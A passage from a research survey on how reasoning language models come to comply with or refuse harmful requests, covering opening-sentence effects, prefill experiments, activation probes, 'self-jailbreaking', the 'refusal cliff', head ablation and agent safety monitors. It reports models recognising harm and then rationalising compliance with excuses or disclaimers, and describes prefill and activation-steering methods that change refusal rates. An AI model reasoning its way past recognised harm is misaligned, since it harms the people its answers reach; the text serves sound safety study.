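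| Opening sentence | Distilled Llama-8B | Distilled Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that someone is asking how to do this | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Reports the same and calls the question concerning | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Sets out to work out how to teach someone to do it | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Sets out to work out how someone could do it | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Sets out to work out how someone might do it | 0.98 | 1.00 |

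All five openings restate the request, and only one expresses any concern. They differ mainly in whether they mention a person who is asking. Yamaguchi and colleagues give scores for 28 openings from six prompts, and the same pattern holds there. Nine describe the harmful thing as something another person is asking for, and none of these scored above 0.07 in the Llama model. Sixteen take up the task in the first person, and their scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.99. A plausible explanation is that mentioning the asker leads naturally to assessing the request, while a first-person opening reads like the start of a homework problem. This can't be the whole explanation, because the scores for first-person openings vary so widely.

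The same openings had similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which hadn't written them. The nine that mention someone asking scored at most 0.15 there, and the 16 first-person ones scored at least 0.51. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned these associations from their shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1. They didn't test the teacher, or try openings from the Qwen model on the Llama model. Alternatively, almost any language model might react to these phrasings the same way. Trying them on a model with a different teacher, such as Qwen3-8B, would help separate the two explanations.

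Even a single opening token can change the outcome. Nearly all chains from these two models begin with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including chains that end in a refusal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) forced the chain to begin with a single safety-related token instead. On the StrongREJECT requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen model. Longer safety phrases, of up to eight tokens, did not consistently improve safety further. The eight-token phrase also raised over-refusal from 5.2% to 22.4% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 38.0% in the Qwen model, so part of the gain in safety came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

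### Two hundred words from another model

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested a longer opening before turning to their main subject, a training method. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from one model and had other models continue from there. One source was the least safe of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other was the safest, with 32 billion. The score is the percentage of answers to the 313 StrongREJECT requests that GPT-4o judged safe:

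| Model that continues | No prefill | Text from the 1.5B model | Text from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

Peng and colleagues report that the safer text raised safety scores by 91.7%. This figure is the average of the relative gains in the four smaller distilled models, where scores rose by 265%, 77%, 23% and 2%. Most of it comes from the smallest model, which rose from 14.0 to 51.1. Without that model the average is 34%. The average gain for all four is 20 percentage points. The reported 36.4% loss from the unsafe text is also an average of relative changes, equal to about 21 points, but the losses varied less between the four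 models.

The largest and smallest distilled models allow a cleaner comparison, because each also continued its own text. Replacing the 1.5B model's text with the 32B model's raised the score by 38 points when the 1.5B model continued it and by 39 when the 32B model did. Having the 32B model continue instead of the 1.5B model raised the score by 22 points after the 1.5B model's unsafe text and by 23 after the 32B model's safer text. The first 200 words mattered nearly twice as much as which of the two models wrote the rest, though the continuing model still made a substantial difference.

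Qwen3-4B's safety score fell from 95.2 to 84.4 even when it continued the safer model's text. More than a quarter of that 32B model's own answers were unsafe, so its reasoning was probably a worse start than what Qwen3-4B would have written. Text from a "safer" model helps only a model that would have done worse alone. The text's unfamiliar style may also have lowered the score.

These effects are large, whereas Macar and colleagues found that sentences taken from other models had little influence on whether a model blackmailed someone. But they inserted those sentences into the middle of a chain, where the model still had its own earlier reasoning and could ignore the addition. In the test by Peng and colleagues, the 200 words came at the start, so the model had no reasoning of its own to return to. The test doesn't show which of those words mattered, and in the distilled models the first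 sentence may have accounted for much of the effect.

### Predicting the ending

If an outcome settles early, it should be possible to predict it early. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) after each sentence of reasoning. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those activations whether the answer would be safe.

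The probe outperformed every method that relied only on the text. For s1.1-7B, a small open model, its F1 score on StrongREJECT was 69, against 52 for GPT-4.1-nano and 27 for guessing at the base rate. F1, which is out of 100, combines the share of safe answers that the probe finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are right. People also did worse than the probe, and those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had learned to rely on irrelevant features such as length.

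The probe's F1 score rose steadily as it received more of the chain, from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction needs about half the chain. They tested only models whose further training on mathematics and science had weakened their safety, and looked only at refusals.

The score can rise steadily even if the outcome doesn't settle steadily. A probe can't reliably predict an outcome that is still equally likely to go either way, so good predictions show that many outcomes are already close to settled. Poor predictions are harder to interpret, because the outcome may be settled in a way the probe can't detect, or it may change again at the end. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), for example, describes a late drop in refusal signals.

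Better probes may not help much with the hardest cases, where the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) examined 508 such trajectories. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an ordinary probe caught 38.4% of them and a classifier that followed the probe's output through the chain caught 42.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Ri and colleagues found a much earlier signal of whether a model would comply or refuse. In four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, they trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning. Given one prompt that ended in a refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The token itself did little to predict the outcome, and the signal grew sharply over the last few positions of the prompt, before the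 model had written anything.

Early prediction of refusals is compatible with the finding that the chain of thought affects them, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Ri and colleagues compared answers to different prompts, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt. A probe can do very well across different prompts by detecting which requests a model usually refuses, even if it can't predict the outcome of a borderline request. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation for a fixed prompt was only 0.045, so most prompts nearly always had the same outcome, and early prediction works for them. The chain of thought affects the outcome for the remaining prompts.

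The same distinction helps explain a disagreement about GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that its outcomes settle gradually, whereas Ri and colleagues found little variation left after the first 20% of the reasoning. Ri and colleagues didn't select prompts for high variance, so many of theirs probably had little variation to begin with. They also forced the model to answer at each point where they cut off its reasoning. If a model would always refuse when it had to answer immediately, but would comply in a third of rollouts where it finished reasoning, forced answers would show no variation.

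Ri and colleagues also looked for sentences where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and sampled 100 answers on either side of each switch. Only 15% to 34% of chains contained one. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about three quarters came when the outcome was already locked. When a switch did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the same direction as the change in the reasoning.

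### Training, size or the choice of prompts

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain why the Llama model decides so early whether to comply. A distilled model imitates finished chains of thought, so it may learn to write text that looks like deliberation without using it to decide, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was also trained with reinforcement learning. But the two models also differ in size and architecture, as Yamaguchi and colleagues partly acknowledge, and only one had documented safety training.

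Size alone is an unlikely explanation. All five distilled models that Peng and colleagues tested were sensitive to the first 200 words of their reasoning, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, fell the most after the unsafe text, by 37 points. However, Peng and colleagues didn't test GPT-OSS-20B, so their results don't show that its training protects it.

The prompts are another possible cause. Each model had its own set of high-variance prompts, and the published examples are quite different. The Llama examples include identity theft and fake news meant to cause panic, while the GPT-OSS-20B examples include a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy, which many people would consider harmless. Borderline cases may take more reasoning to settle. Running both models on the same prompts would test this explanation, if enough of the prompts have uncertain outcomes in both.

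GPT-OSS-20B also settles gradually on choices that don't involve refusal. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They repeatedly interrupted its reasoning and forced it to choose a direction. Its preferred direction changed six times on average before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. The probability of the direction it finally took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the chain to 0.92 in the last quarter. This result makes it less likely that borderline requests alone produced the gradual pattern, but it doesn't separate the effects of training from those of model size.

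Evidence from the models' activations is also mixed. In ordinary chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations, and removing that direction disables refusal with little loss of performance. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed such a direction from their four reasoning models, harmful compliance rose in all of them, but less reliably than in chat models, and performance on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems harder to separate from the rest of the reasoning in these models, both the distilled ones and GPT-OSS-20B.

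A good test of the distillation hypothesis would train one copy of a base model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, then resample both on the same prompts. It would need far more than ten rollouts per cut and a second judge. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a single judge, a copy of GPT-OSS-20B, which was also one of the models under test.

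## Recognising harm and then complying anyway

A model can give a harmful answer because it didn't recognise the harm in the request, or because it recognised the harm and complied anyway. The first failure calls for better recognition, and the second for a stronger link between what the model recognises and what it does. The password trajectory is an example of the second, since the model calls the request fraud in the third sentence and sets the objection aside in the fourth.

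### How often models override their own warnings

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, tried to count both kinds of failure. They gave several reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and judged the answers with Llama-Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They divided each chain of thought into risk awareness (whether the model recognises a danger), risk analysis (how it assesses the danger and the user's intentions) and response strategy (how it plans to answer). A separate model judged whether the risk-awareness part explicitly identified a risk.

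Most unsafe answers came after reasoning that had identified one. Mao and colleagues call this self-jailbreak, because the model's own reasoning does what a user's trick would normally do. It accounted for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers and was more common than missed harm across the model families they tested. They describe three forms:

- In benign reframing, the model supposes an innocent purpose, such as teaching or research, and answers as if the user had stated it.
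- In the warning form, the model treats a disclaimer as enough protection and gives the harmful help along with it.
- In a logical fallacy, the model gets caught in a contradiction or dilemma built into the prompt and reasons its way to a harmful answer.

| Model | Benign reframing | Warning | Logical fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.9% | 57.0% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 39.2% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
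| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 57.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.6% | 58.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.9% | 59.0% | 4.2% |

Adding a warning and answering anyway is the largest category of failure in every model. But any substantive answer counts as a failure under the sorting instructions, with or without a warning, and some of the published examples are mild. In one example from the warning category, a user wants to steal kegs from a beer truck and asks how heavy they are. The model lists legal ways to buy cheap beer, gives the weight of a keg and warns about arrest. Many people would call that a reasonable answer. Two human experts agreed closely with the automatic labels, but they were applying the same strict rule.

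The 93.7% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mentions a risk in chains that don't fail. If it mentions one in 94% of its chains regardless of the outcome, about 94% of its failures will include a mention even if the mention has no effect. The figure does show that recognising a risk was not enough to prevent these failures, but it doesn't show that a later sentence overturned a decision to refuse. The instructions for dividing up the reasoning classify sentences by function, wherever they occur, so a model could note the risk after it had started planning its answer.

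Mao and colleagues have better evidence that reasoning itself does some of the damage. They ran three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests with reasoning switched on and off:

| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

The increase equals 9% to 26% of the harmful answers given with reasoning on. Reasoning may have caused more failures than that if it also prevented some. Still, these models gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests with reasoning off, when self-jailbreak could not occur. Most failures read like self-jailbreak, but it probably causes a smaller share of them.

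### Excuses learned from harmless training

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports the same behaviour in open models that learned to reason through extra training on mathematics, science or programming problems unrelated to safety. The original chat models gave harmful answers to under 5% of the StrongREJECT requests, while the reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%. Both versions were judged by the same low threshold, under which an answer with a single useful detail counted as harmful.

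One of the models, s1.1-7B, was trained on only 1,000 problems, and its training data contained none of the phrases it later used to justify complying, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". When asked how to build a website promoting white supremacy, it first worked out how to do the task, then noted that promoting hate is illegal in many places, and then suggested that the user might be curious or writing a story. Its answer included a warning that such a site is illegal and unethical, followed by steps for building a "mock" version.

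Yong and Bach counted a failure as self-jailbreaking only if the chain contained a sentence arguing that the harmful request was acceptable. By that count, self-jailbreaking explains 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, well below the 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Much of the gap comes from the definition, which can exclude cases where a model notes a risk and then answers with a disclaimer. Without those cases, the DeepSeek-R1 figure falls to about 40% of all failures, which is within Yong and Bach's range, though the comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ.

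In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models also labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests unsafe. The chains are better evidence that the models recognised the harm, because all the StrongREJECT requests were harmful and a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

To test what the excuses do, Yong and Bach measured the activations of s1.1-7B along two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with seeing a request as harmful. In 102 cases, they stopped the chain of reasoning at an excuse and regenerated that sentence until it no longer contained one, keeping everything before it the same. The original excuses raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed them by −0.2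 and 0.1, respectively.

This comparison is well controlled, but it measures only a change in activations. A sentence suggesting that a request is for a story would naturally make the model represent the request as less harmful, whether or not it was already going to comply. In another experiment, pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse made the model refuse more often. Refusal was therefore still possible at that point, although it took outside intervention.

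A further result suggests that an excuse alone doesn't determine whether a model complies. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with about 50 examples of safety reasoning added to its 1,000 training problems, and the share of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. In about 37% of the safe outputs, the retrained model still made an excuse but refused anyway.

### A refusal score for every token

Qingyu Yin and colleagues looked for the override in a model's activations instead of its text. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* uses a linear probe, built in four steps:

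1. Collect harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers.
2. For each one, record the activations in the last layer at the final token before the answer begins.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the refused requests from the answered ones.
4. Apply the classifier to the activations at every token of new trajectories.

If $z_t$ stands for the list of activations at token $t$, the classifier multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

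$$s_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z_t + b)}}$$

Yin and colleagues call $s_t$ the refusal score. A sum of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The probe was right on more than 95% of requests held back from training.

In models with weak safety training, the score on harmful requests rose as the reasoning went on, then levelled off at about the same height as in better-aligned models from the same families. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a drop Yin and colleagues named the refusal cliff. These tokens are nearly the same in every trajectory because they consist of the marker that closes the chain of thought and the line breaks around it. They caused no such drop on harmless requests.

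The small DeepSeek models distilled into Llama and Qwen both have the cliff, and it is steeper in their deeper layers. Qwen3-Thinking and Microsoft's Phi reasoning model, which are safer on the same tests, show little or no drop, and their scores can rise at the end. Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but something suppresses the refusal just before they answer.

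### Switching off the suppressing heads

Yin and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention heads. Each layer of a transformer runs many heads in parallel, and each head brings in different information from earlier tokens. To estimate what a head contributes at the cliff, they passed its output alone through the probe. Most heads had little effect, but a few pushed strongly against refusal.

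They then ablated these heads by setting their output to zero while the model ran. Without ablation, the two small DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to between 19% and 38% of the requests in two test sets. Ablating about 3% of heads brought that rate below 10%.

The ablation provides causal evidence, which the refusal score alone does not. A low score and a harmful answer might occur together because both depend on the prompt. An ablation removes only the heads and keeps the prompt and the rest of the model the same, so any consistent change in the answers must come from removing them.

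The experiment doesn't show when those heads have their effect. Yin and colleagues define the ablation as scaling a head's output at every position in the text, so it can change the reasoning as well as the closing tokens. Removing heads also damages a model, which may then produce fewer harmful answers just because it produces fewer coherent ones. Yin and colleagues kept the number of heads small because removing many can make the output collapse. Removing randomly chosen heads for comparison would help rule out general damage as the explanation.

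*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) makes that comparison in a different setting. Models often answer a dangerous multiple-choice question with a letter but refuse the same question in open form. Ablating ten heads that favour the answer letter in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.64 and raised a measure of refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed very little. The effect was specific to the chosen heads but small, and weaker in Qwen3-8B.

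Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose training data. For each example in a safety set of about 40,000, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score during the reasoning, then fine-tuned only on the 700 examples with the largest drop. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attack success fell as follows:

| Model | Before | 700 examples | All examples |
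|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The smaller set also preserved slightly more of the models' general knowledge. But the main comparison doesn't include models trained on 700 random examples, and Yong and Bach got a larger reduction in another model with about 50 randomly chosen examples. Small amounts of safety data often work well in these models, so the result is weak evidence that the cliff identifies especially useful examples.

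### What a high score means

In the probe's training data, every refused request was harmful and every answered request was harmless. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting harm and ignoring refusal. Separating the two would require harmful requests that the model answered. The probe also learned only from activations at the last token before the answer, when the model is about to reply. The same activations may mean something different in the middle of the reasoning.

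The low score at the end is easier to trust than the high scores on the plateau. The probe was trained on that final position, and a pure harm detector should have stayed high there, because the request is as harmful as before. On the plateau, a high score may mean that the model has recognised the harm, not that it will refuse.

Simple arithmetic settles part of the question. Suppose the model writes a certain token with probability $p$. The chance of harm beforehand is an average over that token and the alternatives:

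$$h_{t-1} = p\,h_t + (1-p)\,h_{\text{other}}$$

Here $h_{\text{other}}$ is the average chance of harm if the model writes something else. Rearranging gives

$$|h_t - h_{t-1}| = (1-p)\,|h_t - h_{\text{other}}| \le 1-p,$$

so a token with probability 0.99 can change the chance of harm by at most 0.01. Once the model has begun to close its reasoning, the remaining closing tokens are almost certain, and they can't change the outcome by much. The only real choice in that stretch is whether to stop reasoning or continue. If a model was going to stop there anyway, its true chance of refusing was the same just before the cliff as just after it. A score that falls steeply across those tokens must have been wrong as a forecast on one side, and the models' harmful answers suggest that it was wrong on the plateau.

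In the earlier part of the plateau, the reasoning could still go in different directions, so resampling from there and counting the refusals can test whether the model was going to refuse. With a score of 0.9, if about 90 of 100 rollouts end in a refusal, the model was going to refuse and the rest of the reasoning reversed that. If only ten do, the plateau shows that the model had noticed the harm but was going to comply anyway.

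In a related experiment, Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the models answer at once. The cliff shrank and refusals became more common. Some of the plateau may therefore reflect a real readiness to refuse that further reasoning weakens. But the models would normally have continued reasoning.

### Noticing without acting

Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured recognition and refusal separately in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. Each layer of a transformer makes two additions to the running activations, one from attention and one from a feed-forward part called the MLP, which processes each token separately. For each addition, they tested how well a probe could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They also measured how much the addition favoured refusal words over words of agreement, and whether it did this more for harmful requests.

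In a comparison of 18 base models with their chat versions, the harmfulness of requests could already be read from the base models, and further training didn't consistently make it easier to read. But the MLPs' push towards refusal words on harmful requests grew in all 18 pairs. This is the best evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate abilities, and that safety training mainly strengthens the second. A model could therefore fail at either one. In some successful attacks, Weng and colleagues found weak signals of both harm and refusal, while in others recognition was stronger but produced too little push to refuse.

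In six Qwen reasoning models, harm remained detectable throughout the chain of thought, though less clearly in the middle. The MLPs pushed only weakly towards refusal a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. This push jumped only at the start of the answer, to a median of 16.8 on Weng and colleagues' scale. It was nearly as strong there with reasoning switched off.

That pattern fits reading the plateau as "harm noticed", but it doesn't prove that the decision comes late. The measure depends on words such as "sorry" appearing as the next token, and a model is unlikely to write one mid-sentence in its reasoning, even if it is certain to refuse. Most of these models are also of the kind that lacked a cliff in the earlier study, so the result does not replicate the cliff.

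### Late reversals and early outcomes

The cliff seems to conflict with the finding that a single opening sentence often settles the outcome. Differences in the prompts may help explain this. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests whose outcome varied from one chain to the next, while Yin and colleagues used standard collections of harmful requests, many of which may nearly always get the same response. Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict, because Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the outcome was often settled early in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models with a cliff.

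The measures differ even more. Resampling measures what the model goes on to do, whereas a probe measures a signal that may not predict it. Yang and colleagues, whose experiments with forced opening tokens appeared earlier, tracked another refusal signal in the same distilled Llama reasoning model. They took directions linked to refusal from the ordinary chat version of Llama and measured how strongly those directions appeared in the reasoning model. The signal was similar in both models while they processed a harmful request. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat model but dropped sharply in the reasoning model.

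In the same model, then, one signal of refusal disappears at the first token of the reasoning and another lasts almost to the end, so they can't both track the chance of a refusal. The early collapse could also simply reflect that a reasoning model's first token begins its reasoning, whereas a chat model's begins its refusal. But when Yang and colleagues added the refusal direction at the first token, unsafe answers fell to 7.4% in the Llama model and 15.0% in the distilled Qwen model, much as they had when a safety-related token was forced, so the opening can clearly change the outcome.

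The most likely way to reconcile these results is that the models often settle on complying early, continue to register the harm as they reason, and produce excuses along the way. The excuses would then only look like turning points. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that most switches in the direction of the reasoning had no significant effect on the answer.

It can't be the full explanation. Switching reasoning on made the Qwen3 models less safe, and cutting it short made the models with a cliff refuse more, so later reasoning must change some outcomes. The written chain also partly determines whether the model refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered activations in the distilled Llama model. This reversed a refusal in 39% of cases when the chain was held fixed, and in 94% when the model rewrote the chain under the same alteration.

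The 102 sentence pairs from Yong and Bach, each an excuse and its harmless replacement, could be used to test directly whether the excuses lead the model to comply. One could resample from both sentences in each pair and compare how often the model complies. The test should also keep removing excuses as they reappear, as Macar and colleagues did with other sentences. If the model complied just as often without the excuses, it would have been writing them after it had already decided to comply.

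## What it means for a trajectory to be unrecoverable

Yong and Bach found that a model could still refuse after writing an excuse for complying, but only when they altered its activations. Whether such a trajectory counts as recoverable depends on whether outside help is allowed. "Unrecoverable" has at least four meanings:

- The model did not turn back in this run.
- The model almost never turns back from this point when left alone.
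- The model does not turn back even with a small intervention, such as a short reminder about safety.
- The harm is already done, because someone has received the text or an agent has taken an action that nobody can undo.

If the model in the password trajectory sets the fraud objection aside and writes the email, that run has not recovered. But the chance of a harmful ending after the fourth sentence was 0.95, so about one continuation in 20 would still have ended in a refusal, and a reminder might have produced many more refusals. Even after the model wrote the whole email, a filter could have withheld it from the user.

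### One run is weak evidence

A model that fails once may still have been able to succeed. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests this by sampling several continuations from the last valid step before a reasoning error. It calls a failure "locally recoverable" if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. Some failures were locally recoverable, but others persisted in every continuation.

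The result depends on the number of tries, as an attack success rate does. The new continuations also start before the error, so a success shows that the model could have avoided the mistake, not that it could have corrected it afterwards.

A single refusal is equally weak evidence of safety. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) therefore proposes measuring "harmful reachability", the probability that a sampled continuation of limited length is harmful. With a yes-or-no judge, this probability is the starting value $h_0$ for outputs up to that length.

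Showing with 95% confidence that a model has less than a 1% chance of recovering from a given point in its reasoning takes about 300 rollouts from that point, with no recoveries.

### States that a model never leaves

An absorbing state of a Markov chain is one that the chain never leaves once it enters. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A language model generating text is a Markov chain if the state is the whole text so far, because nothing else affects the probabilities of the next token.

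It may seem natural to make harmful output the absorbing state, but Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, do the reverse. They assume that refusal is absorbing, and they treat harmful content as a set of states that a safe model should rarely reach. The chance of ever reaching it is

$$p_0^\top (I - Q)^{-1} Q_{\text{harm}} \mathbf{1}.$$

Here $p_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state from which harm is still possible, $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between those states, and $Q_{\text{harm}}$ holds the probabilities of moving from them into harm. The final $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that sums the probabilities over the harmful states. The inverse matrix gives the expected number of visits to each state.

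Suppose there is just one undecided state. With each sentence, the model has a 70% chance of staying undecided, a 10% chance of refusing and a 20% chance of turning harmful. It stays undecided for $1/(1-0.7)$, or about 3.3, sentences on average, so its chance of reaching harm is $3.3 \times 0.2$, or about 67%.

Kao and colleagues call a model safe if this chance is tiny from every state that can lead to harm. This standard is very strict because those states include a text one word short of a harmful answer.

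Kao and colleagues also offer a theorem about training in which each update makes the model more likely to stay in a refusal, and the updates shrink by a constant factor. According to the theorem, enough updates can make the chance of leaving as small as desired, and in one example 65 updates bring it below 1%. But the formula does not cap probabilities at 1, and in that example the chance of staying in the refusal starts at 0.7 and passes 1 at the sixth update. They rescale the values in their simulations to correct this. They also assume that fine-tuning edits the transition probabilities directly, so the theorem is weak evidence about real training. Their tests on real models scored the safety of answers and did not measure how often a model abandons a refusal.

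Whether harmful text is an absorbing state, one that a trajectory cannot leave, depends on the definition of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) rules out recovery by definition, because it treats a harmful response as harmful whatever tokens follow, just as a robot that has hit an obstacle has failed whatever it does next.

In ordinary generation, the end of the answer is the only state a model can never leave. Before that, every token has some probability, so the model could in principle abandon any refusal or harmful answer. The sampling rule can remove that possibility. If a top-p limit excludes the only word that could begin a retraction, that word's probability drops from, say, 2% to zero. Whether a model can recover from a given text therefore depends partly on the sampling rule.

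### The arithmetic of turning back

Suppose a trajectory has turned unsafe, and let $r_t$ be the chance that the model turns back at the $t$-th sentence after that, given that it hasn't done so already. If a model that turns back stays safe, the chance of recovery within $n$ sentences is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - r_t).$$

With a constant chance of 2% per sentence, the model recovers in $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or 45%, of runs over 30 sentences. If the chance instead starts at 20% and halves with each sentence, it recovers in 35%. The totals are fairly close, but the prospects of a run that is still unsafe are very different:

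| Sentences since going wrong | Will still recover by sentence 30, constant 2% | Will still recover by sentence 30, 20% halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% |
| 3 | 42% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 18% | Almost 0% |

Suppose a run reaches the point of no return when fewer than 5% of its continuations will recover. With the halving chance, this happens at the third sentence. With the constant chance, it happens at the 28th, and only because the text is about to end. If the text could continue forever, every run would eventually recover with the constant chance, but at most 35% would with the halving chance. In general, some runs never recover only if the chances $r_t$ add up to a finite total. With the halving chance, they add up to $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + \dots = 0.4$.

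A falling recovery rate across many trajectories does not prove that any particular trajectory is becoming less likely to recover. Suppose half of all unsafe trajectories have a constant 40% chance of recovery per sentence and the other half have none. The overall rate starts at 20%, then falls to 15%, 11% and 7% over the next three sentences, because trajectories that recover are no longer counted and a growing share of the rest cannot recover. Each trajectory's own chance of recovery stays the same, so none becomes unrecoverable partway through. To find out whether a trajectory's own chance is falling, researchers have to resample that trajectory at several points.

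Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*. They took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B to problems from a 2026 competition, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the solutions they show, the model often reached the right answer from early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. This looks much more like the halving chance than the constant one. However, the original token limit still applied, so later cuts left less room to start again, which may explain some of the decline.

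### When an agent has already acted

Agents give the clearest cases of harm that is already done. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 runs. At each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. They used fixed rules to assign each step a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The violated level is absorbing, meaning that a run that reaches it cannot leave, because nobody can unsend an email or take back leaked data.

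They define a point of no return as a level from which the agent has more than an 85% chance of committing a violation within five steps. Its existence depended on the type of task:

| Task | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Under 5% |
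| Debugging code | 2 of 67 | Under 5% |

This "point of no return" is a forecast of what the agent will do if no one intervenes. The email has not gone out, and a person or a monitor can still block it. Dhodapkar and Pishori rely on that chance to intervene, since their monitor raises an alarm when the forecast is bad. On 72 held-out test runs, it caught 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged four of the 34 safe ones.

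Every communication run ended in a violation, so reaching the mild level made that outcome no more certain than it was at the start of the task. Reaching it mainly shows that the violation is near. The labels also exaggerate the certainty, because they depend on which tools the agent used and not on what it wrote. An agent that read customer records and then emailed a properly anonymised summary could still count as having leaked data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that one of their headline results, that every agent eventually commits a violation if it runs forever, follows from how they defined the levels.

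Pooling the tasks causes a version of the mixing problem described above. Across all tasks, agents at the mild level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% at the critical level. The mild level looks worse only because so many of its agents were doing communication tasks.

A monitor has to act before the harm, and counting alarms alone can hide how often they come too late. Gu and colleagues checked whether safety monitors raised an alarm no later than the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm. Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs but only 24.4% in time. The larger of their two monitors failed to act in time in 21.7% of unsafe runs and interrupted about a quarter of the safe ones. A language model chose the last step at which harm was preventable in each run, and it counted an attempted irreversible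 action as harm even if the attempt failed.

### Starting the assistant's turn again

Many trajectories that look lost turn around with very little help. Zhang and colleagues, whose long prefills nearly always defeated the models' refusals, also found a way to bring the refusals back. In a chat model's input, a short header made of special tokens and the word "assistant" marks where the model's turn begins. Ordinary safety training places refusals directly after this header. The method reuses it in the middle of an answer:

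1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, make a temporary copy of the unfinished answer.
2. Add the header to the end of the copy, as if a new turn were beginning.
3. Let the model write up to 20 more tokens there.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, stop the original answer and return the refusal. Otherwise discard the copy and continue.

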